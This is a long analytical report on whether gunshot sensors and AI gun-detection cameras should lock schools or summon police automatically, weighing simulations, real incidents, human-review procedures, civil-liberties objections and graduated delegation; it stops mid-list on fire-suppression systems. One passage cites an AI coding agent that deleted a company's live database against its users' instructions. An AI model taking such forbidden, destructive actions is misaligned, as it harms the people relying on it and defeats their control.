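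The supplier gave more detail at a school board meeting a month later. In The Herald Star's *Hancock schools to install shooting detection system district-wide* (2026), Jeffrey Peluso of the security company Security 101 names the product as Shooter Detection Systems. Alerts with a map of where the shot was fired will also go to a monitoring station, and the company will draw up a "call-response sheet" with police and other emergency services.

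Neither description makes clear whether a detection will lock any doors. Jeff Woofter, the board's president and a former sheriff, asked for alerts to go to all staff because this could speed up a lockdown, which suggests that he expects people to do the locking. The equipment may well be able to lock doors itself, since the British catalogue entry for the same maker's indoor system lists a link to access control. It is also unclear whether the monitoring station will check a detection before the police act on it or only receive a copy. Elsewhere in the state, the president of BridgeValley Community and Technical College told West Virginia Executive's *Keeping Schools Safe* that the college's new gunshot sensors allow automatic lockdowns. If Hancock's system only sends alerts, the three seconds cover only the alert, and how quickly doors are locked will depend on whoever reads it.

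### How long attacks last

Attacks are short, as advocates say. Of the 41 in the U.S. Secret Service study, 18 ended within one minute, 28 within two and 34 within five, and none lasted more than 15. Police arriving from off campus ended none of them. Active shooter incidents in all kinds of places between 2000 and 2013 were also short, though less so, according to FBI figures reproduced by NCJRS (2016), a US government reference service on criminal justice. Of the 63 incidents whose duration was known, 23 ended within two minutes and 44 within five. At least two-thirds of all 160 incidents were over before the police arrived.

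A thirty-second review would have taken up at least half of each of the 18 shortest school attacks. But locking doors may not help much in an attack that short. Thirty-six of the 41 attacks ended where they began, and in 22 of them the attacker harmed only one person. Locking the other classrooms would have protected people the attacker apparently never tried to reach. In 16 cases the attacker used a blade, which a gunshot sensor cannot detect. In one of these, the attack with the most victims, a pupil with two kitchen knives injured 20 people in about five minutes.

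An automatic lock could help most in attacks where a gunman moves through a building for several minutes. These attacks are a minority, though they include some of the worst school shootings. A human review of a few seconds also takes up a smaller share of these attacks than of shorter ones.

Neither set of figures shows when each victim was hit. McGeehan's claim about the first few minutes follows almost automatically from the durations, because an attack that lasts three minutes can only cause casualties in those three minutes. The claim doesn't establish how many people a gunman hits in the particular ten or thirty seconds that a sensor would save, which is the number required to support the argument.

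There is better evidence for the more basic claim that locked doors protect people. Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and colleagues (2023), in *Can School Lockdowns Save Lives?*, examined drills and real attacks and found that lockdowns can reduce deaths and injuries. In a later summary, *The School Lockdown Drill Dashboard*, Schildkraut, Nickerson and Grossman report that lockdowns were associated with 59 per cent fewer casualties and 63 per cent fewer deaths in real mass shootings at schools. These lockdowns were not assigned at random, and staff can more easily complete a lockdown if the attack starts slowly or far from the classrooms, so part of the difference may be due to differences between the attacks.

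The Security Industry Association's *Locked Doors Save Lives in K-12 Schools* (2026), a summary of research at Texas State University, reports casualties about three times higher behind unsecured doors. In the attacks it covers, between 2000 and 2025, no attacker defeated a lock, and every forced entry was through broken glass. The association represents companies that sell such equipment, but the findings only partly support automation. Locksmith Ledger's *School Shooting Study* reports that 29 of 47 doors whose status was known were unlocked or propped open at the time of the attack. A remote command could have secured the unlocked doors if they were shut, but not those propped open. A school that keeps its classroom doors locked all day needs no detector to lock them, which removes both the delay and the risk of a false alarm.

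### What simulated attacks show

A US government experiment comes closest to testing this cheaper alternative. The *SIMEX 20-6 After-Action Report* (2020), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes 24 virtual-reality simulations of a shooting in part of a high school. People played 10 teachers, 20 students, an administrator and the gunman, while software controlled more than 300 other students. In half the runs, classroom doors locked automatically when closed. In the others, a teacher had to hold down a lock for three to six seconds, to imitate fumbling with a key.

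With self-locking doors, half the classrooms completed the lockdown, compared with 30 per cent with manual locks, and 26 per cent of students ended up safe instead of 18 per cent. On average, the self-locking rooms locked 43 seconds before the attack began, while the manually locked rooms locked 15 seconds after. But this 58-second gain did not significantly change the number of casualties. The person playing the gunman had learned to walk into a classroom with the weapon hidden before the door closed. CISA points out that a different strategy might have produced a different result. A modest effect could also easily go undetected in 24 runs, though these were enough to detect the effect of an armed school officer, whose presence was associated with casualties of 7 per cent instead of 13.

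The same experiment tested the removal of an approval step. In half the runs, teachers could announce an attack over the loudspeakers themselves, and in the other half they had to call the front office to have it announced. Removing the step had no significant effect on the outcome. The gunman used the announcements to avoid the officer and surprise people, and an automatic loudspeaker warning would have the same drawback. But the participants knew that an attack was coming and probably reacted faster than real teachers would, so the experiment may understate the value of a system that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions.

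Simulations run entirely by software are much more favourable to sensors. Dai, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *A Multi-agent Simulation for the Mass School Shootings*, modelled students who run or hide, a gunman who walks the corridors looking for targets, and a police officer who enters after five minutes. They compared floors with and without a gunshot detection system. Their headline result is a fall in casualties from 24.0 to 12.2 per cent, with 100 students and an attack of six minutes. Other six-minute results vary widely:

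| Students | First floor plan, without and with detection | Second floor plan, without and with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6% and 16.8% | 19.6% and 16.8% |
| 100 | 24.0% and 12.2% | 32.2% and 26.6% |
| 150 | 13.1% and 10.7% | 23.6% and 22.1% |
| 200 | 25.5% and 15.8% | 29.4% and 27.0% |

The headline figure is the largest improvement in the table, and the smallest is about 1.5 percentage points. Much of the benefit also comes from assuming that the system tells every student where the gunman is after the first shot, while without it students out of earshot learn nothing, even from loudspeakers, telephones or fleeing classmates. The model therefore compares a perfect alert with no alert. It measures the effect of running away earlier and does not include the effect of locking doors.

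Lovejoy, McDonald and colleagues (2021) included automatic locks in *Investigating an Active Shooter Defeat System with Simulation and Data Farming*. They simulated 45,000 attacks on one floor of a military preparatory school at West Point, New York, with 340 people inside. They varied eight factors, including the gunman's entrance, accuracy and rate of fire, and let the emergency response take from zero to 30 minutes. In half the runs, the building had a prototype called JASPR, which combines gunshot detectors, cameras, panic buttons, alarm beacons, text displays and remotely controlled locks. In the simulation, people understood at once that an attack was under way if the building had JASPR, and otherwise took a random time of up to 30 seconds.

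The presence of JASPR was the strongest predictor of the number of deaths. It also made the speed of the emergency response almost irrelevant, because the locks kept the gunman out of most occupied rooms while help was on its way. By contrast, *Comparing policy decisions for active shooters using simulation modeling*, which covers schools, small businesses and large campuses, identifies response time as the largest influence on casualties. The two results are compatible if locks mainly delay the gunman long enough for responders who would otherwise arrive too late.

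JASPR helped least when the gunman entered through the cafeteria, where many people were already in view and locks were of little use. It also helped less in attacks that would end quickly anyway. This is a serious limit for schools, because two-thirds of the real school attacks in U.S. Secret Service data were over within two minutes. In the simulation, a gunman who killed himself did so after one to six minutes, and the others could continue until help arrived. The simulated attacks were generally much longer than the real ones, so the locks had more time to make a difference.

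Lovejoy and colleagues tested JASPR only as a complete package, so it is impossible to tell how many lives were saved by the locks and how many by the alarm beacons or the better information for police. The JASPR team's leadership funded the research. The researchers recommend further work on the timing of the locks and the risk of trapping people on the wrong side of a door.

Simulated gunmen are also unusually simple. *Learning Event-Based Shooter Models* (2026) notes that they usually follow hand-written rules, such as standing still, wandering at random or heading for the nearest person. The gunman in the West Point model followed a planned route and did not adapt his plans to the system. The gunman in the virtual-reality experiment was played by a person who did adapt, and the faster locks made no measurable difference to casualties in that experiment.

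These studies support the view that early warning and locked doors can save lives in a long attack by a moving gunman. None of them changes only the lockdown delay, from three seconds to ten to thirty, so they do not provide a figure for the lives saved by each second of faster lockdown.

### Apalachee and the fast human trigger

A sensor's advantage also depends on what it replaces. It may save minutes if the alternative is a teacher trying to telephone the front office, but staff at Apalachee High School in Winder, Georgia, had panic buttons, which are faster. On 4 September 2024 a gunman killed two students and two teachers there, and nine other people went to hospital. Peetz (2024), in *A Panic Button May Have Saved Lives in Ga. School Shooting*, reports that every staff member wore a badge with a button, which the district had been using for only about a week. Three presses call a team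 of school staff. Eight or more set off an alert across the campus, give the police the location and, if the district's rules provide for it, start a lockdown.

Several staff members pressed their buttons. Chris Hosey, director of the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, said that the school's protocols and the alert system had prevented a much larger tragedy. This is plausible, but he said it on the day of the attack, and we can only guess how many more victims there would have been without the badges.

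Campus Alert Archive's *The Badge That Said "Hard Lockdown"* puts the first badge alert at 10:22 and the gunman's surrender to school officers at 10:30. The compilation is anonymous and partly reconstructs events from news coverage. One teacher saw "Hard Lockdown" on a classroom screen before hearing any shots. The compilation also reports that the alert went out in 22 seconds, but does not make clear when the count begins.

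If the delay is measured from the first shot, a system as fast as Sheridan's would have saved about 19 seconds. If it is measured from when the teacher pressed the badge, most of the delay was in the alert equipment, and a sensor connected to the same equipment would have been delayed too. The sensor would then have saved only the time the teacher took to recognise the danger and press eight times, which was a matter of seconds according to the archive. Such a short saving considerably weakens the case for acting first, as it did with the quick reviewer in the earlier worked example.

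People can also act before a gunshot sensor has anything to detect. At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, an employee sent a lockdown alert through a phone app as the gunman approached. Woofter had this kind of warning in mind when he asked for a panic button in Hancock County's system. The West Virginia Legislature's *Alyssa's law* already permits wearable panic buttons in every public school, if there is money for them, and requires that they be able to start a campus-wide lockdown notification.

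But according to a state legislative investigation that Peetz recounts, some teachers missed the Uvalde alert because of poor Wi-Fi, or because their phones were off or in drawers. Others may not have taken it seriously, since the school often used the app to report nearby police chases. A system that locks the doors itself avoids these failures because no teacher has to read a message. That is a good argument for automating the locks, but a badge can trigger automatic locks as easily as a microphone can. A sensor helps when nobody can press a button, for example because the only witnesses are wounded or running, or because the shooting starts in an empty part of the building.

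### What earthquake warnings add

Earthquake early warning systems have a much longer public record of acting without human approval. An earthquake sends out weak waves at about six kilometres a second and destructive ones at about three and a half. Sensors near the source detect the faster waves, software estimates the earthquake's size and position, and a warning travels ahead of the destructive waves at close to the speed of light.

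An earthquake's destructive waves take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres from the source. If detection and analysis take eight seconds, 21 seconds remain, so a 30-second human review would finish after the shaking had begun. Even without that review, places within about 28 kilometres get no warning, just as a faster lock cannot protect people who are in the same room as a gunman.

The US Geological Survey runs an earthquake early-warning network, ShakeAlert, for California, Oregon and Washington. The San Francisco area's BART railway uses its warnings to slow trains automatically, since a slower train is less likely to derail and stops sooner. Some fire stations use the warnings to open their engine-bay doors before shaking can jam them and trap the engines inside. In Japan, railway sensors cut the power to high-speed trains and apply the brakes. No high-speed train carrying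 passengers derailed in the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, partly because this system worked as intended and partly because engineers had strengthened the viaducts.

These networks also produce errors. In January 2018 the Japanese system processed two small, simultaneous earthquakes as one larger one, and some trains in Tokyo stopped. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened, and the Geological Survey withdrew the alert. Operators can tolerate such errors because a needless response delays a train by a few minutes or opens a door that a firefighter can close. They can also choose how strong the predicted shaking must be before their equipment acts, with a lower threshold for a door than for a train.

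The comparison supports automation in a school where, likewise, a person could not respond in time and acting on a false alarm would do little harm. Quietly locking an outer door may meet both conditions. Sheridan's lockdown of every building at once is a harder case, because people cannot simply carry on after a false alarm.

Earthquakes are also easier to learn from. Small ones happen constantly, so engineers can compare thousands of detections with the actual ground movement and correct the software. A school can test its system with blanks, but it will almost certainly never have enough real attacks to measure how well the system performs in one. A warning also has no effect on an earthquake, whereas the gunman in the virtual-reality experiment changed his behaviour when he heard it.

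The comparison with earthquake warnings fails most clearly when a detection points to a person. The response to a false earthquake warning is to brake, open a door or take cover, but a false camera alert can send armed officers towards a particular pupil, as happened over the bag of crisps in Maryland. A gunshot sensor that only locks doors is more like the earthquake network, because it reports a sound and a place. If it also sends officers to that place, anyone standing there becomes a possible suspect.

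## The case for human confirmation, and the case for cutting the link

Critics of automatic action disagree about how much a human check would solve. Some accept the sensors but want a person to approve every lockdown and call to the police. Others think a detection should never lead to force or confinement, even if a reviewer confirms it. The dispute affects products already on sale, because companies usually include human review with the gun-detecting cameras they sell.

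### Who checks an alert, and how

Four companies describe their procedures in some detail. ZeroEyes (2026) describes its own in a leaflet about its operations centre, and Cobalt AI and Omnilert describe theirs on the sales pages *Detect. Verify. Lock Down* and *AI Gun Detection*. VOLT AI's chief executive explained its method to Igbonoba. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) also describes what happens when an Omnilert alert reaches a school.

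| Company | Who looks | At what | What follows if they approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes | Its own analysts, who are police and military veterans | The flagged image, and other camera angles if available | The analyst contacts the 911 emergency line and the site's security staff |
| Omnilert | Its own operators or the customer's staff | For school staff, video and enlarged pictures of the object | School officials decide whether to involve the police, and the software can lock doors and sound alarms |
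| VOLT AI | Its own "validators", based around the world | A few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment | The validator alerts the school or the police |
| Cobalt AI | A trained security operator | Live video with a box drawn around the object | The software locks doors and notifies emergency services |

A ZeroEyes analyst is supposed to check whether the gun is real, how the person is behaving and who else is at risk. The company says this takes three to five seconds at its fastest, but a school can't infer much about the usual time from that. The Eastern Michigan engineers put the delay before a ZeroEyes notification at 25 to 30 seconds. In the earlier worked example, acting before a thirty-second review made sense if at least 6 per cent of alarms were true. With a five-second review, about 29 per cent would have to be true. Confirmation is therefore much easier to defend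 if the company's best time is also its normal one.

The procedures also differ in how much the reviewer knows. ZeroEyes analysts see no live video, and their screens stay blank until the software flags a gun, according to a company statement in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). This protects pupils' privacy, but the analyst has not seen what led up to the alert. VOLT's short clip shows some of what happened beforehand. Omnilert lets school officials, who may recognise the pupil in the picture, decide whether to involve the police.

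### Context, questions and accountability

The main argument for confirmation is that people can use information the software doesn't have. In the Robinson school district, the software raised alerts for a theatre prop sword and a marching band's dummy rifle. Anyone who knew that the school was rehearsing a play could have dismissed the sword at once, but the software had only the video. One interviewee in Carder (2026), *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, overstates this advantage by claiming that a human operator "never gets fooled by context".

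Someone in the school office can also check an alarm by ringing the drama teacher, looking at another camera or sending a colleague down the corridor. Walk-through weapon scanners already work roughly like this, because a guard who hears the alarm searches the person or the bag. Nashville Scene reported that when Antioch High School in Nashville piloted scanners from Evolv, 10 per cent of students needed a second search and the searches found no threats. If each of those alarms had locked the building, the school could not have opened. The guard's search also produces new evidence, while a remote analyst often re-examines the picture that misled the software.

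But a reviewer who answers in five seconds has no time to telephone anyone, so the fast check that companies advertise uses little of the context that makes people worth consulting. A school can partly avoid this problem by reviewing its own alerts, as Omnilert allows. A deputy head who already knows about the play doesn't need to call anyone, but may be teaching when the alert arrives.

Confirmation also records who made the decision. Cobalt says it logs the operator's identity, the time and the reasoning each time someone approves or dismisses a detection. If a lockdown injures a pupil, investigators can ask that operator what was on the screen, and an employer can retrain or dismiss a careless one. Without a named approver, everyone involved can blame someone else. Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes this complaint about the Maryland search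 over a bag of crisps in *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man After AI Mistakes Doritos Bag*. Stanley divides the fault among the school, the vendor, the security staff and the police, and objects that none of them seemed to face any consequences.

### Delay and nominal approval

Human confirmation delays the response to a real attack, and the delay could be much longer than usual if the reviewer hesitates or nobody answers.

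Approval can also become a formality. Dmitry Sokolowski, VOLT's chief executive, told Igbonoba that the company tries to make each case clear enough for a "quick, split-second decision". The reviewer sees an object that software has already marked as a gun, and may believe that children will die if they wrongly reject the alert. Most people would lean towards approving it. No human check can guarantee the results that some companies promise. ZeroEyes claims that human verification "ensures zero false positives", and Cobalt claims that it "eliminates false lockdowns" caused by objects such as umbrellas. Even a correct rejection may not stop the police from responding. Matthews reports that in the Maryland case they arrived although someone had already cancelled the alert.

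Reviewers are also expensive. In 2022 Stanley predicted that companies would drop human review if gun detection became a commercial success. ZeroEyes has so far done the opposite, doubling the size of its operations centre in 2025, according to a company release in Police Magazine, *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026). But the Eastern Michigan prototype already uses GPT-4.1 in place of a human reviewer, and as such models improve, other designers will probably be tempted to do the same.

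### Why some critics would cut the link

People who would cut the link argue, partly from arithmetic, that even an excellent reviewer is not enough. In the earlier example, a detector with one false alarm in ten years, at a school where attacks come once in a thousand years, had a precision of about 0.9 per cent. If a reviewer rejected nine in ten false alarms and never rejected a true one, precision would rise to about 8 per cent. Roughly eleven of every twelve approved alarms would still lock children in or summon the police when there was no attack.

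Another argument is that alerts affect the state of mind of the officers who respond. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, bases this argument mainly on ShotSpotter, the city gunshot detector. EFF's *Gunshot Detection* explains that ShotSpotter's human reviewers listen to each suspected shot on headphones. On 25 January 2024, Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert approached a boy of about 14 in his own backyard. They heard a bang, which turned out to be fireworks, and an officer opened fire. The boy was not physically hurt. Hochhauser, who recounts the case for EFF, argues that officers sent by such an alert arrive on edge and are more likely to draw their guns, and that cities should remove the system. Matthew Guariglia, an EFF analyst, told The Flaw that an alert "heightens the level of danger" for anyone at the scene.

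One case doesn't show how often this happens, and officers responding to an ordinary emergency call might also have fired at the bang. But people who expect gunfire are plausibly quicker to shoot. A reviewer can reduce the number of false alerts that reach the police, but doesn't calm the officers who respond to the rest. They may even trust an alert more if they know an expert has approved it.

Critics also expect the errors to fall unevenly by race. Hochhauser notes that cities use ShotSpotter mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Even if the sensors were equally accurate everywhere, residents of those neighbourhoods would live with most of the false alarms. ZeroEyes told Undark that its product carries "no risk of bias based on skin color" because it does not use face recognition. That addresses one possible source of bias, but not where customers put the cameras or how armed officers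 treat the people they find there. In Stanley's view, the officers' treatment of a Black teenager made the Maryland incident life-threatening.

An alert can also give officials a reason to search someone. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, described weapon detectors to Undark as "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines". In Cook County, which includes Chicago, nearly a third of the arrests that followed ShotSpotter alerts had nothing to do with a gun, according to a leaked prosecutors' report cited in WIRED's *Here Are the Secret Locations of ShotSpotter Gunfire Sensors*. Some residents may welcome those arrests, but the city bought the sensors to detect gunfire. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms raises a similar objection in *The Hidden Costs of Wi-Fi Gun Detection* (2025), arguing that detection by Wi-Fi "automates suspicion itself" in schools,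 where American law already makes searches easier.

Drawing on experience as a teacher, Branch (2025) argues in *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* that AI cameras take money away from counsellors, who have better evidence behind them. Undark reports that Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, is spending about $20 million on Evolv scanners. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for camera software in 165 schools, Matthews reports, or about $3,400 a school. That whole budget would pay for only a handful of counsellors. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, told Undark that feeling watched also harms pupils. The magazine cites a 2022 paper that linked heavier school surveillance with lower maths scores and fewer college enrolments, though schools that buy more cameras may also differ in other ways.

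The objections to cost and surveillance are objections to having the detector at all. Disconnecting a camera from the locks and the police saves almost nothing if the school keeps paying for the software, and the camera still films the pupils. Okoh and Marika Pfefferkorn, who co-founded a coalition against criminalising pupils through technology, argue in Baltimore Beat's *Baltimore County Must Protect Black Children From Dangerous AI. Here's How* that AI surveillance "should have no place in public education". Someone who worries only about armed officers could keep the detector but stop it from summoning them.

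### The real guns that detectors have found

Defenders of the link reply that cutting it loses true warnings. When Chicago's mayor decided in February 2024 to end the ShotSpotter contract, alderman Chris Taliaferro protested in an email to NPR that the system helped officers reach gunshot victims sooner (Michigan Public, 2024). This benefit depends on officers being available to respond. Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago for the time being, dispute continues* (2024) describes a night in May 2023 when the sensors correctly detected more than half a dozen shots, but police took over half an hour to arrive. They found an officer, Areanah Preston, fatally shot on her front lawn. Chicago has since stopped using ShotSpotter, but a public safety pilot may include ZeroEyes gun detection cameras, according to CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include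 AI-powered gun detection system* (2026).

Carder contrasts a school district whose AI system found six real guns with another where a "similar system" mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon. Nashville officials gave the same figure in March 2026, and Hoodline's *Weapon Scanner Nabs Nashville Dad With Gun at Glencliff School* (2026) attributes it to Evolv's walk-through scanners. The crisps alert, in Maryland, came from a different kind of system, Omnilert's camera software. A scanner sounds its alarm at an entrance, where staff can search the person immediately. The six guns are therefore good evidence for detection followed by a human check, but not for letting a camera lock doors.

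One scanner detected a pistol on a father who had come to fill in school paperwork. Police told a local station that another had flagged a student's loaded gun, according to Hoodline's *East Nashville Teen Nabbed After School Scanner Flags Loaded Gun* (2026). In Texas, police charged a student in November 2026 after a scanner detected a firearm, KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports. Removing these guns may have prevented a shooting, but nobody can tell how many of their owners would have fired them.

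Cameras have found real guns too. On 30 November 2023 ZeroEyes alerted police in Hobbs, New Mexico, to people with a gun in a swimming pool's car park. According to a company announcement in SecurityInformed, they were shooting clay targets dangerously close to a street, and officers detained them and charged one of them. In another company account, ZeroEyes' *Real World Gun Detection. Real World Results*, an alert about armed people outdoors late at night led to several arrests and recovered firearms. The company presents "No lockdown required" as a selling point. Both alerts were useful because police went to the scene, and an automatic lock would have added little to either.

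The companies' totals are harder to interpret. In a release in Police Magazine, ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 "confirmed" gun detections since 2023. A month later, in a statement to Undark, the company described more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". If both refer to the same count, some of the confirmed guns were fake. Omnilert advertises over 3,000 "AI gun detection events" in 2025 but does not break them down. Even an alert for a real gun may not be useful, depending on who is carrying it. At Antioch, where the cameras had missed the gunman's pistol, the system detected the guns of the police officers who ran in afterwards, according to Safe Schools for Alex's *It Flagged a Bag of Chips. It Missed the Gun*.

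So it is hard to know how much early warning a school would lose by cutting the link. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial weapon detectors work, in schools or elsewhere. Stanley argued in 2022 that cameras would rarely give much notice, because a gunman can keep the weapon hidden until the last moment. The Antioch gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even a camera that saw him clearly as he drew the pistol might have given people only a few seconds' warning.

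Early warning doesn't always require detection software either. In June 2026, camera operators in Palmerston North, New Zealand, were watching a disturbance when a man appeared to point a gun at a group of people. They guided officers to the man, and police arrested him without incident and recovered a firearm and ammunition, according to New Zealand Police's *Caught on camera* (2026). But few schools could afford to have someone watch every screen. David Wrzesinski, Robinson's safety director, told Igbonoba that no employee could concentrate on the video as consistently as software does.

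### Where the two objections conflict

Those who want human confirmation and those who want to cut the link agree that no sensor should lock down a school or summon armed officers by itself. Some critics make both arguments. Stanley calls it "grossly irresponsible" to let AI trigger an armed response, but also argues that people should have checked the picture before officers went out. Branch would make such systems a last resort, and wants real-time human review wherever schools use them. The two arguments are consistent if human review is a second-best protection for schools that won't give up the technology.

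The two sides disagree about what a good reviewer would achieve. If trials showed that reviewers caught 99 per cent of false alarms, people who want confirmation would have most of what they asked for, but people who want the link cut would still object that the remaining false alarms would send officers in expecting a gunman. They might also fear that a trusted check would persuade more schools to buy cameras.

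How far apart the two positions are depends on the response. Most of the harms that critics of the link describe come from armed officers, so their arguments are much weaker against locking an outer door that people can still open from inside. A school could also send its own staff to look before anyone calls the police. That would have been sensible for the bag of crisps, but if the gun were real, it would put an unarmed adult in danger.

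## The case for delegating only limited actions

A school can let software lock the doors of one corridor without also letting it call the police. People who favor limited delegation want someone responsible for the building to decide in advance which actions the system may take alone, where, and for how long, and to leave every other action to a person.

Advocates of immediate action also rely on decisions made in advance, but Sheridan School District had decided to lock every building at once. Under the middle view, administrators would have to justify each action separately, and might have approved automatic locks only for the building with the gunman.

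### Pre-authorised limits

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out this approach for computer security. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which specifies a class of actions that software may take alone and the bounds on them. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software takes these actions at machine speed, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the software may not take it.

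One of Ghanem's examples is a block on a source of network traffic that expires automatically. If software detects thousands of password guesses from one address, it can block that address for a fixed period. A mistaken block shuts out a legitimate user for a while, but it ends even if nobody notices the mistake. Disconnecting a live server is riskier. Ghanem would let software do it alone only if the server can be restored automatically and someone has tested the restoration.

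Five properties of an action determine how much authority the software gets:

- **Consequence:** how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
- **Time-criticality:** how long the decision can wait, compared with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether an independent check on the software's judgement exists.
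- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an opponent can manipulate the evidence.

Ghanem's rules conflict when a single camera alert could lock a classroom door. One rule lets software act alone if the action is easy to reverse and there is no time for review, which is true of locking the door. Another limits software to giving advice if there is no independent check and a mistake could do serious harm, which may also be true here. It is safer to apply the advice-only rule until a second kind of sensor provides that check.

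Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. It covers only software security, and Ghanem warns that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often cannot be undone. Unlike blocking an internet address, a physical response can cause people to panic or fall on the stairs.

The advice on enforcement also applies well to security sensors. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database although its users had told it to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a backup, and the agent's supplier responded with technical barriers, such as separating test data from live data. Likewise, a school that does not want its software to summon police is better protected by leaving out the connection to the police line than by a setting that tells the software not to use it.

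Auditing automatic actions should be easier in a school than in a computer network. Ghanem proposes checking a sample, because security software may take far more actions than anyone could review. A school whose doors lock automatically a few times a year can investigate every case.

### The rejected takeoff

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) summarises a mathematical model in which the right division of authority changes within seconds during an emergency. Fixed limits keep the same division throughout, so they may not suit every moment of it.

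When an alert indicates an engine failure as an aircraft accelerates along a runway, the pilot's response depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise to take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide what to do and, if stopping, start to slow the aircraft.

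The model compares the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot with the expected loss from giving it to a computer, once the alert has sounded. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The sensor can raise a false alert.
2. The pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may resemble an engine failure, or can hesitate because it is unclear whether the alert is true.
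3. A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions produce the result. Suppose the computer chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time, while the pilot chooses wrongly 4 per cent of the time and hesitates another 20 per cent. A wrong choice does 100 units of harm. Hesitation does 1 unit of harm early in the run, when plenty of runway remains, and 100 units just before V1.

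| | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.04 × 100 + 0.20 × 1 = 4.2 |
| Almost at V1 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.04 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 = 24 |

The pilot should decide early in the takeoff run and the computer should decide near V1, even though neither's ability to judge engines has changed. The better choice switches from the pilot to the computer when the harm from hesitating reaches 30 units.

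Inagaki's full model gives the same pattern. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. Inagaki therefore concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

The result depends on the pilot and the computer being fallible in different ways. In the simplified example, authority would stay with the pilot at every speed if the pilot never hesitated, or with the computer if it never erred. Better information for the pilot also helps. Cockpit displays show "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in a later experiment that Inagaki recounts, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could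 also shift to the computer.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) applies similar reasoning to a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking ahead. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger and the driver responds in time, whereas automatic braking requires only detection. If, to use invented figures again, the computer detects 90 per cent of such dangers and drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings, warnings would prevent 63 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking 90 per cent. The two are equally likely to be triggered by mistake, but needless braking does more harm because another car may hit the braking car from behind.

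Waiting for more evidence can reduce these mistakes, but it also leaves the driver less time to react to a warning. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't need that reaction time. This supports automating last-moment responses and leaving earlier decisions to people. In some combat aircraft, for example, the computer issues a warning to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond and a crash into the ground is imminent.

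### Locking only what a gunman could reach

In a school, the gunman's distance from each door matters in the same way as the aircraft's speed. During a 30-second review, a gunman walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover 45 metres. Doors within that distance need to lock automatically, while a person can decide about the rest in time. A five-second review cuts the distance to 7.5 metres, so a school with quick reviewers can delegate much less.

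The distance also depends on how fast the gunman moves. Someone running at four metres a second covers 120 metres in half a minute, which is most of the building in many schools. A school that plans for a runner and has slow reviewers would end up with a policy close to Sheridan's. But most of the attacks in the U.S. Secret Service study ended where they began, so planning for a runner would mean locking many doors to guard against an uncommon case.

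Zone locking applies this idea by locking one corridor or wing at a time. *Lockdown Procedures and AI* recommends that emergency plans include graduated responses, from securing only the outer doors to locking a department or the whole site. The harm from a false alarm is then roughly proportional to the number of people in the locked zone. But zone locking requires a system that can locate the threat correctly, and Sheridan's could not even identify the right building.

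Another limit is to lock a door only against entry, so that people inside can always leave. This resembles what Inagaki and Sheridan call soft protection. In their example, the steering wheel stiffens when a driver begins a dangerous lane change, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Such a lock on a classroom leaves the people inside in control, but it does not help a pupil caught in the corridor.

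Automatic expiry works less well for door locks than for blocks on internet addresses. If a block expires during an attack, the software can detect the next attempt and block the address again. But there may be no time to relock a classroom door if the lock expires while a gunman is waiting quietly outside. For classrooms, it is safer to keep the door locked and give the reviewer a time limit, after which an unanswered alarm passes to someone else. Expiry makes more sense for an outer door that locked because of one doubtful camera alert.

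### How fire-suppression systems release gas

Fire engineers have long delegated a much more dangerous action. Computer rooms and similar spaces often have systems that flood the room with gas to put out a fire without water. The release is irreversible, and the gas can harm people who stay in the room. Committee papers on the American standard for these systems give the example of HFC-227ea (National Fire Protection Association [NFPA], 2023). People may spend up to five minutes in air that contains 10.5 per cent of this gas, but only 1.13 minutes at 11 per cent.

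Release is nevertheless usually automatic. Under the US workplace rules reproduced by FindLaw, an employer whose system floods a room with gas above the maximum safe level must provide automatic release, together with an alarm that gives staff time to get out. A typical release has five steps:

1. One detector raises a first-stage alarm, but no gas flows.
2. A second detector must agree. The insurer AXA XL recommends placing the detectors in two independent zones and requiring an alarm from each, to reduce false releases.
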